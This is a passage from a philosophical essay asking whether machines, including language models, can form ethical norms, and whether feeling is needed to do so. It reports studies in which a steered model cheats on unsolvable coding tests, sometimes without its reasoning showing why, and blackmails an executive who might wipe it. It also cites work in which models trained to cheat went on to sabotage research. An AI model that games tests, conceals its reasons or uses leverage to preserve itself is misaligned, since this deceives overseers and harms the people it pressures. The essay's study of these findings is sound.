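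Valence alone can't explain these results, because the "happy" and "sad" vectors both made blackmail less common. The model's output also contained fewer moral objections to its own plan when the researchers reduced the "nervous" vector. Vectors with the same valence can lead to different actions, just as guilt and anger do in people, though both are unpleasant.

In programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated in about 5 per cent of runs at the lowest setting of "desperate" and about 70 per cent at the highest. In one example, it cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate, so anyone who judged its reasoning by its words would have missed the cause. This is a problem for tests like MoReBench.

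Steering resembles the experiments with bitter drinks, because the researcher adds a feeling, or the model's version of one, that has nothing to do with the facts of the case. Disgust added this way barely affected people's moral judgments, while the added vectors strongly affected the model's behavior. The comparison is loose, because blackmailing someone is different from judging a blackmailer. Still, changing the "desperate" vector can apparently override whatever the model has learned about threats.

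Other teams have found similar patterns. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that emotion representations stay consistent across datasets and languages, and that researchers can steer them, especially for sadness, anger and fear. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering worked in all nine models tested, including GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. The measured shift ranged from 17 to 7,591, but the differences depended more on how each model arranges its internal numbers than on how strongly it represents emotion.

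These findings don't show that a model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues say explicitly that the "functional emotions" they describe don't imply subjective experience. They think the model mostly acquired the vectors in its first stage of training, as a way of predicting what characters in stories will do. The same vectors activate for the emotions of the user, a fictional character or the assistant. The researchers also found no lasting internal state that belongs to the assistant, although the model can look back at earlier parts of the conversation.

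*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that steering can't settle the matter, because amplifying a concept that helps predict text will naturally change the text. Better evidence would be an internal state that follows the system's own history and that the emotions in human writing can't fully explain. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a commentary from Luo Lab, a Stanford neuroscience laboratory, calls it debatable whether such studies can teach us anything about emotional computations in brains.

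The missing history is a serious gap for norm formation. The man who told the secret still feels guilty after that conversation ends, and the guilt returns when the next friend confides in him. An emotion vector may be very active while a model reads about a betrayal, but the episode has no later effect on the model unless someone stores the conversation or trains the model on it.

### Moral rewards

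Developers can train a model by directly rewarding moral outcomes. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi did this with a small Google model, Gemma 2, which played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The researchers compared a selfish reward with moral ones. The utilitarian reward was the two players' combined points, and the deontological reward penalised betraying a player who had just cooperated.

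The table shows how these rewards can reverse the model's incentive. It uses invented numbers and assumes that the other player cooperates again.

| The model's move | Selfish reward | Utilitarian reward | Deontological reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 |
| Betray | 4 | 4 + 0 = 4 | −3 |

Models trained with moral rewards learned to cooperate, and a model that had first learned to play selfishly could unlearn that strategy. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to other two-player games with different payoffs. This generalisation is narrow, since the new games offered the same kind of choice in the same format. The experiment doesn't show that the training would carry over to other kinds of moral behaviour, such as keeping a secret.

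Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour more broadly than developers intend. Sofroniew and colleagues cite research by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage research. If cheating at programming generalises so widely, honesty might too, although it could be harder to teach because a good habit has to hold in every situation, while a bad one can appear in any of them.

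A model trained on moral rewards is closer to the man with the secrets than Delphi is, because the results of its own actions change how it behaves. But the researchers decided that the other player's loss should matter, and when they used a selfish reward instead, the same model learned to betray the other player in the same game.

### Whose judgments the model learns

Raters don't always agree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons, although they had the same instructions and passed the same screening. Developers often turn such disagreements into a single answer. If three out of five raters accept telling a spouse a friend's secret, a majority vote records it as acceptable. A model can then match the record perfectly without reflecting the other two raters' objections.

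Moral disagreement grows when researchers sample people from more countries. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues collected almost 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should save, from people in 233 countries and territories. The preference for saving the young over the old was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues gave an OpenAI model questions from an international survey of values. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of people there, with a correlation of −0.70.

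Delphi had the same limitation. It judged kissing on the cheek to be normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it judged eating with the left hand to be normal in India, where many people find it offensive. Simon Münker found that language models tend to make the moral intuitions of different cultures look more alike than they are, according to a summary of his study in IACAP/AISB's *Joint Conference on Philosophy of Computing and AI* (2025).

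A broader sample would correct some of this, but *A Word on Machine Ethics* asks what a representative sample of moral situations would be. Pollsters can compare a sample of people with a census, but no comparable record exists of the situations in which someone might betray a confidence.

In the same proceedings, the philosopher Luca Rivelli argues in *The Ethical No-Free-Lunch Principle* that no amount of data can remove the need for human choices. He combines three obstacles, one of which is Hume's is-ought gap. Rivelli applies it even to training on books about ethics, because a model trained on the sentence "lying is wrong" learns only that people write it. If the books support conflicting theories, the data also give the model no basis for preferring one of them.

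The mathematical results known as no-free-lunch theorems present another obstacle. They imply that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning method beats any other. Suppose a program has been taught that it is wrong to tell a secret or write it down, and must now judge two other acts, leaving a private letter on the table and raising an eyebrow at the right moment. Each act could be wrong or fine, so there are four possible moral codes. Whatever the program answers, it will get both right under one code, one right under two codes and neither right under the fourth. On average it gets one of the two right, the same as tossing a coin. To do better, the program must treat some codes as more likely than others, and Rivelli argues that in ethics doing so is itself an ethical choice.

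Rivelli calls his remaining obstacle the ought-is gap. Someone who applies an abstract rule has to adapt it to the situation and to the claims of the people in it. He admits that this is the weakest of the three obstacles, and that machines able to learn continuously from their surroundings might partly overcome it. His claim that people must always take part also assumes that ethics concerns only human beings, which many defenders of animals would reject.

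The argument about learning is sound, but it applies to people as well. The girl who learned about secrets from three rebukes also had to expect some rules more than others. Those expectations came from evolution, earlier experience or both, and nobody chose them for her. So the theorems show that every learner starts with assumptions, but not that people must deliberately choose a machine's assumptions. In practice, developers do choose the data, the training method and the raters, so Rivelli's recommendation that they document and justify these choices makes sense even if his principle is a little too strong.

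Awad and colleagues give an example of how people might use what a machine learns without simply accepting it. A program could study which patients doctors chose to treat during a ventilator shortage and discover considerations that appear in no official policy. Some of these might be sensible and others prejudices. Awad and colleagues would have ethicists and clinicians decide which are which, with input from the public.

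### Machines in the discussion

The public can also take part before training. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Saffron Huang and colleagues report in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that the participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The resulting principles overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. A model trained on them showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's list, and was about as capable. But the participants mostly voted without debating the proposals, and the chatbot's users in other countries had no vote.

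Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a machine a larger part in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named their system the Habermas Machine. It works in small groups, usually of about five people:

1. Each member writes a private opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common position.
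3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner.
4. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it in the same way.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the procedure. The revised statements also gave weight to objections from the minority, which a simple vote would have ignored.

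Such a system might have drafted the friends' exception for people in danger after reading the man's excuse and the woman's complaint about the secret. It would help less in the case of the baby with the drunken carer, because it collects opinions only from people in the group. Those people also never answer one another directly. Habermas wanted people to accept a norm because of the reasons they had exchanged, whereas the machine selects wording that they will probably accept. People may accept a statement because it is vague, even if no one has given good reasons for it. For example, a statement that everyone should "treat private matters with care" would probably rank highly, although it wouldn't help the man decide what to do.

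### Conventions without people

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli studied populations of 24 to 200 copies of a language model, with no people involved. In each round, two copies chose a name, usually a single letter, from the same list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each copy had access only to its own last few encounters and wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group. Even so, whole populations settled on one name.

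Some names became the convention more often than chance would predict, even when a single copy without any memories had no preference between them. The bias therefore came from the interaction, and testing one copy by itself wouldn't have revealed it. Small groups of copies that stuck to a different name could also overturn an established convention, as the confederates did in the experiments with people. The share of copies needed to do this varied widely between models.

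These are conventions, not ethical norms. A copy matches its partner to gain points, and if the whole population changed from one letter to another, nobody would be worse off. The game gives copies no way to blame each other for choosing the wrong letter. By Bicchieri's definition, a social norm also requires people to believe that others think they ought to follow it, but the copies needed only to predict what their partners would do.

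An experiment with something at stake had less encouraging results. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues let groups of language-model agents fish in a shared lake and talk between rounds. The agents could discuss limits and ask one another to respect them, which is much closer to forming a norm than the copies' agreement on a letter was. Most models used up the fish, and even the best one avoided this in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The idea that helped most came from the researchers, who prompted each agent to consider what would happen if everybody fished as much as it planned to. The experiment tested only models available in 2024.

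### Between weak and strong ethical AI

Delphi is slightly away from the weak end of Saariluoma's spectrum because it can judge cases for which nobody gave it a rule, such as shouting in a burning library. But it is trained only to predict what crowdworkers would say, so if it arrived at a better rule than theirs, its answers would be marked wrong wherever they differed from the crowdworkers' answers.

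A chatbot trained on written principles is also fairly close to the weak end, even though it criticises its own answers, because people wrote the standard it uses. The Habermas Machine goes further in one respect, because it can write a rule that no member of the group had thought of. The group then decides whether to accept the rule. Saariluoma proposes almost exactly this division of labour. The valence comes from the members' opinions, so if those opinions were cruel, the system would draft a cruel rule.

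Ashery's populations had the most independence, since no person chose the winning letter. That alone doesn't make them the best example of strong ethical AI so far, because a copy that switched to a different letter would only lose points, and the others would have no reason to reproach it.

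## Whether a machine must feel in order to form norms

When someone passes on a friend's secret, the friend is hurt, and her hurt starts the argument that leads to a rule. A copy of a language model that loses points for choosing the wrong letter probably has no such reaction, only a lower score. Whether a machine could form norms without anything like hurt depends partly on what we mean by emotion in a machine.

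### Data, variables and felt experience

A machine can have data about human feelings, such as survey results showing that most respondents were distressed when a friend passed on their news. It can also have an internal variable that works like valence, rising and falling with events and changing what the machine does next. The emotions in EEGS, the feeling nodes in LIDA and the emotion vectors in language models are all roughly of this kind. Or it could have felt experience, such as pain at a loss.

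Having data about feelings, having a state that affects behavior as a feeling might, and actually feeling something are different, and one doesn't guarantee another. Data about distress can be stored in a file without affecting anything. A variable that drops whenever a program leaks confidential information can make the program more discreet, whether or not the drop feels like anything. A newborn baby presumably feels pain without having any data about other people's pain.

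*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from sentience. Phenomenal consciousness is the subjective feel of any experience, including a neutral one such as seeing a square. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Most of the dispute about machines and morality concerns sentience.

| Stage | What a machine seems to need |
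|---|---|
| Recognising what happened | Data about feelings, since the friend's hurt is part of what happened |
| Appraising it as bad | A variable that works as valence, or data and an instruction to treat distress as bad |
| Learning from it | A variable that changes later behaviour |
| Generalising to a rule | Many cases, and some expectation of which differences matter |
| Arguing for the rule | The ability to give, weigh and revise reasons, which may or may not require felt experience |
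| Adopting the rule and blaming those who break it | A recognised place in the group, and possibly felt experience |

Programs already carry out simplified versions of every stage up to and including generalising, and explaining how they do so doesn't require assuming that they feel anything. People use feelings at these stages, but a machine may do the same job by other means. It is harder to say whether a machine that feels nothing could argue for a rule, hold others to it, or understand why it matters.

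### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines such creatures in moral life. They give to charity, betray their friends and apologise, all without sympathy or guilt. She thinks algorithms resemble them in a limited way, because algorithms make decisions that help and harm people but feel nothing. Her argument that neither can be a moral agent goes roughly like this:

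1. To act for a moral reason, one must value something.
2. Only a being that can feel pleasure or pain can value anything.
3. Algorithms feel neither.
4. Algorithms therefore cannot act for moral reasons, so they are not moral agents.

Véliz admits that she can't prove the third premise, but adds that she can't prove it about rocks either. She supports the second premise, which is the controversial one, by claiming that nobody can know what it means to inflict pain without having felt pain. If a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back, it is unclear that her pain was the zombie's reason, since the zombie has never felt any. A person who considers hurting someone can imagine the result and flinch, whereas an unfeeling machine has only a list of "values" with numerical weights.

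Semler replies that we can also understand pain from the outside. A machine could know who is in pain, that they want it to stop, how it affects what they do, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the machine to know its obligations. Someone whose friend betrays him may come to understand disloyalty better, but he could already understand it well enough to avoid being disloyal. People also know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they don't know what an octopus feels.

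Véliz had anticipated part of this reply. She requires people to have felt some pleasure and pain, but not every kind. Someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler asks why a little experience should make so much difference. Having been sad doesn't entitle anyone to say they understand depression, so any further understanding must come from somewhere else, and perhaps all understanding of it could.

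That last step is the weak one. As Semler acknowledges, the people in these examples have all felt something, so the examples show only that someone can understand a harm without having suffered that particular harm. Semler also describes a zombie that hurts someone, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. But a zombie by definition behaves exactly like a person, so the example doesn't show whether engineers could build an actual machine that does this without having feelings.

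Semler has a better case on motivation. Véliz follows Hume in thinking that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act morally, and concludes that an agent needs feelings. But many philosophers define a desire as a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. A teacher who wants a marker to write on the board need not have any particular feeling of wanting it. If desires work like this, an internal variable could play the role Hume gave to the passions. Hume's claim about motivation would then support giving a machine something like valence, but it wouldn't show that the machine must feel it.

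### The argument from psychopathy

Some people think that a sufficiently intelligent machine would become a moral agent even without feelings. Véliz uses psychopathy to argue against them:

1. Psychopaths can be highly intelligent and can report what other people think is wrong.
2. They lack guilt, remorse and sympathy.
3. They don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons.
4. Their lack of emotion explains why they don't respond.
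5. A machine that felt nothing would lack the same emotions, so intelligence alone wouldn't make it respond either.

The third premise is doubtful because research on psychopathic offenders has found mostly small differences in their moral judgments. They may recognise moral reasons but give them little weight, in which case, as Semler suggests, they are moral agents who behave badly. The fourth premise is also questionable because psychopaths have other problems, including difficulty controlling their own behaviour, that could explain the same failures.

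The inference from how psychopaths behave to how an unfeeling machine would behave is even weaker. A psychopath who feels no guilt still has anger, boredom and a liking for money, and these compete with other people's interests. A machine that felt nothing would have none of these temptations. It would pursue whatever goals its training had given it, which might be terrible or might be entirely about other people's welfare.

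Even if the argument succeeded, it would concern moral agency rather than the ability to contribute to a norm. Suppose one of the friends is a psychopath who proposes, purely because he is tired of quarrels, that nobody repeat a confidence unless someone is in danger. The others could test his rule by considering how it would affect everyone, and his indifference wouldn't make the rule worse. But his indifference would be a good reason not to let him decide alone when somebody is in danger.

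### Imitation and reasons

Another objection to machine morality doesn't depend on feelings, though people often raise the two together. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, argue that a system trained to imitate people's moral choices misses the reasoning that makes those choices ethical. They compare this to chess, where a program can either learn which moves lead to victory or copy grandmasters, which requires no definition of victory. Developers who don't know how to define the goal of ethics are tempted to use the copying method.

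Génova and colleagues argue that if one action is more ethical than another, the difference lies in the reasonableness and good will behind it, not in how many people choose it. A machine that imitates people copies only what they choose, so it misses what makes the choice ethical. They ask whether developers should include sadists in the sample of people the machine imitates. Developers who leave the sadists out already have a view of right and wrong that didn't come from the sample.

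This is a good argument against treating a survey as a moral authority, but a weaker one against machines in general. A system could copy people's reasoning as well as their verdicts, and use that reasoning to criticise some of the verdicts. Génova and colleagues would answer that machine learning still ends in mechanical, rule-following behaviour, and that no set of numbers can express a person's worth. But a program can use numbers internally without treating people as numbers, just as a doctor can read a patient's blood results without treating the patient as a number.

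Adding feelings would not solve the problem either. A robot that suffered whenever it disagreed with the majority would imitate people more faithfully. If the objection is right, the robot lacks the ability to ask whether the majority has good reasons, and it could lack this with or without feelings.

### Agency without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defend what they call "mind-less morality". They think an artificial agent can do good or evil without free will, feelings or other mental states. Something counts as an agent if it meets three conditions:

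- **Interactivity:** it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Suppose a messaging assistant answers requests, sends reminders unprompted and revises its own rules for sorting messages. Whether it meets all three conditions depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features we choose to observe. A user may see the assistant change its rules and conclude that it does, while an engineer who reads the code sees one fixed procedure for learning.

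Morality then works as a threshold on what we observe. If the threshold is zero private messages forwarded without permission, the assistant is morally good as long as it forwards none, and evil if it forwards one.

Véliz objects that a hurricane can cause harm without anyone's help, and nobody calls it a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders could answer that a hurricane doesn't revise its own rules. They call an agent accountable if it is the source of a good or evil act, and responsible only if it also has the right intentions. Véliz's stronger objection is that calling something a moral agent already implies that we can praise or blame it. This agrees with the usual meaning of the term. According to *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, part of what it means to be subject to moral standards is being answerable for one's behaviour under them.

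Much of this disagreement is about the word "agent". Floridi and Sanders want to say that the assistant did something wrong, and Véliz wants to make sure we blame the people who built it. We can do both, but someone still has to choose the threshold. In this example, the assistant follows or breaks a norm about private messages that it didn't help form, so the theory doesn't show that function is enough for norm formation.

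Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen treat machine morality as a matter of degree in their 2009 book *Moral Machines*. As Génova and colleagues explain, the book places machines on two independent scales, autonomy and sensitivity to values. Machines low on both have only "operational morality", those high on both are full moral agents, and those in between have some degree of "functional morality". An autopilot, for example, has a lot of autonomy but is sensitive to few values, whereas a program that advises doctors on confidentiality may be sensitive to several but unable to act on any of them.

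Under functional morality, a designer can ask what a machine notices and what it can do unaided without first finding out whether it feels anything. Véliz doubts that this will produce good behaviour. She argues that instructions are only stand-ins for moral reasons, and that a program told never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Its designers could add an exception for vaccination, but they would miss the next case. A defender of functional morality can reply that such a machine doesn't function well enough yet. Feelings are also imperfect stand-ins for moral reasons, since a screaming toddler upsets even people who know that the nurse is right to give the vaccine.

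Véliz also writes that we can only programme an algorithm and can't persuade it with good reasons. That looks less certain now that language models revise their answers when users give them reasons. But they may also revise a correct answer when a user merely insists, so a revised answer alone doesn't prove that a model responds to the quality of a reason.

### Saariluoma's world without people

Saariluoma's 2021 paper supports both sides of this dispute. It first presents a theory of meaning that seems to rule out strong ethical AI, then argues for such AI.

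To support that theory, Saariluoma imagines that a virus kills everyone on Earth. A century later, an ant walks across a famous painting in a gallery, or across its guidebook. The marks are all still there, but they mean nothing to the ant. Saariluoma concludes that signs carry information only when a mind connects them to what they stand for. He rejects the simpler idea that we give words meaning by pointing at things. We can point at a red object but not at redness, and he gives "allowed" as another example of a word that pointing can't explain.

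If he is right, when a program prints "passing on secrets is not allowed", the words mean something only because people can read them. His view that people must decide what is relevant, because formal systems leave out the subject matter, leads to a similar result. Yet Saariluoma ends the paper by claiming that there is no conceptual barrier to stronger ethical AI, which contradicts the two barriers he has just described.

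He could try to resolve the conflict by pointing out that, in his model, machines only propose norms. The people who read a proposal can supply its meaning, but the machine still has to judge relevance, because it chooses what to propose before anyone reads it. Suppose a program records 20 yes-or-no details of every leak, such as whether it happened at lunch or followed a promise. A rule can require a detail, require its absence or ignore it, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible rules. Someone who read one every second would need about 110 years, so something has to narrow the list before people can pick the sensible rules.

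If designers choose a few promising details in advance, the program may work well. But it then depends on human judgment at the start as well as the end, so letting people review its proposals doesn't by itself remove the conflict.

A weaker theory of meaning would be better. The thought experiment shows that ants can't read, but not that only human minds can interpret signs. Suppose a robot, instead of the ant, used the guidebook to find the painting and then closed the blinds to protect it from the sun. Saariluoma could say that this isn't real understanding, but the guidebook would still have guided the robot without a person interpreting it. Similarly, a current language model that reads about the man and his colleague will probably pick out the broken promise, rather than the lunch, as relevant. It learned to do so from human writing, but people also learn what is relevant partly from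 one another.

The thought experiment about a world without people is more convincing as an argument about ethical norms. The robot could still use the guidebook, but a norm like "do not betray confidences" needs a group as well as an interpreter, and there would be nobody to protect or to hold to it.

### Machines with something to lose

In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed that a machine should have interests of its own. Engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* asks whose goals these are. Living things keep their temperature, energy and other internal states within the limits they need to survive, a process called homeostasis. Man and Damasio want machines to regulate themselves in a similar way, with self-preservation as the goal behind their other goals. According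 to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they think a robot that could sense danger to its existence might develop an "artificial equivalent of feeling" to guide its behaviour.

In reinforcement learning, this would let a robot's own condition determine how good an outcome is, instead of a separate score for each outcome. As a simplified example, suppose a robot works best with its energy at 0.8, and its energy has fallen to 0.5, leaving a gap of 0.3. If it recharges to 0.7, the gap shrinks to 0.1, and the improvement of 0.2 can serve as its reward, r. A designer still chose the target of 0.8, though we didn't choose our normal body temperature either, since it evolved.

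In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) built a small version of this idea, a neural network that classifies images of handwritten digits. The digits it encounters can raise or lower its learning rate, which makes it vulnerable to the things it classifies. The researchers changed the relationship between images and labels over time, as if a 3 gradually came to count as a 5. The self-regulating design adapted better, especially when the changes came fastest. It has an internal variable with real effects on the network, but the experiment gives no reason to think that the network feels pain when its learning rate falls.

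Having something to lose wouldn't make a machine care about anyone else. A robot that must keep itself running has a reason to protect its battery, but it has no obvious reason to keep a person's secret and may even have a reason to reveal it. The language model that blackmailed an executive over his affair did so in a scenario where he might wipe it.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) tested in simulation whether agents that regulate their own internal states to preserve themselves would also learn to help a partner. Being able to observe the partner's internal state didn't lead agents to help, but they learned to do so when the partner's state directly affected their own. Helping also developed as agents learned to read a partner's state from its outward expressions.

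In an invented example, helping moves an agent 0.1 further from its own best state and moves its partner 0.3 closer to the partner's best state. An agent that only observes its partner's need loses 0.1 by helping, however accurate its information is. If the agent is coupled to its partner, so that half of the partner's improvement also counts as its own, it gains 0.15 and loses 0.1, which gives it a reason to help.

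But the designers built in the coupling, so the simulation doesn't show that concern for others grows out of concern for oneself. Coupling also isn't the same as a norm. Someone who can't bear to see a friend cry can relieve his own distress by comforting her or by leaving the room. An agent coupled to one partner has no reason to care about a stranger, or to object when another agent hurts that stranger. For a norm, it would still need a general rule and a group that enforces it.

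### Proposing a norm and adopting it

A machine might be very good at proposing norms and still have no right to put them into force. A human visitor who heard the friends quarrelling could also suggest an excellent rule about secrets, but it wouldn't be their rule until they accepted it. The visitor has ordinary human feelings, so feelings alone don't give anyone this authority.

One reason to let people rather than machines decide which norms to adopt is that people have to live under them. Habermas requires the agreement of everyone concerned, and a machine that feels nothing isn't concerned in his sense, because no rule can make its life better or worse. Feeling therefore matters more for adopting norms than for proposing them. If a machine could suffer under a rule, it would have a claim to be heard, but not to decide for everyone else.

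Accountability is another reason, because if a hospital's program adopts a rule that exposes patients' secrets, the patients need somebody who can answer for it. Véliz points out that locking a robot in a cell punishes nobody, because the robot doesn't value its freedom. Calling the program the decision-maker would mainly help the people who built and bought it. *When Doctors and AI Interact* adds that people can recognise a decision as their own and accept responsibility for it, which a machine without consciousness cannot do.

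Dörfler and Cuthbert, in *Dubito Ergo Sum*, would leave most moral issues to people because they think AI can't doubt itself. They want machines to recognise their limits and ask for help, which they regard as a much harder problem than identifying those limits. A program can already report that it is only 60 per cent sure of an answer without ever questioning the goal behind the answer. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, similarly argues that training by optimisation can reinforce a behaviour but offers no way to examine whether the norm behind it deserves reinforcement. Richter also worries that people who leave moral judgment to machines will get worse at it, since critical judgment needs resistance and a chatbot may just agree with them.

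One argument against letting only people adopt norms is that they sometimes do it badly. The care-home staff, for example, adopted the seven o'clock bedtime without consulting the residents. A program might report the residents' distress when no person objected, and the staff could ignore the report. This is a good reason to make the staff respond to the program's findings, but a weaker reason to let the program set bedtimes, because the residents and their families have a better claim to that authority.

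Human approval can also become a formality if the staff defer to the program. They then take the blame for the program's rules, and requiring a signature won't fix this. They need time to consider proposals and real power to reject them.

Semler raises a more general challenge with the example of a robot judge. If moral agency doesn't require consciousness, critics can't exclude the robot just because it feels nothing. They have to explain why a particular decision needs someone who feels. For sentencing, they might say that a defendant is entitled to a judge who knows what losing one's freedom is like. It would be much harder to make a similar argument about a rule for how long a messaging service keeps deleted messages.

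Speed is another difficulty, since a program that blocks leaks may have to react to a new kind of leak before any committee can meet. People could authorise it in advance to tighten a rule temporarily, and review every change afterwards. This arrangement would itself be a norm about how the program may change other norms. But review comes too late if the harm is irreversible. A patient's records can be unsealed the day after a program seals them, but the loss of privacy can't be undone once people have read published records. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned, in a passage Dörfler and Cuthbert quote, that if machines act too quickly for people to intervene, we had better be quite sure their purpose is the one we really want.
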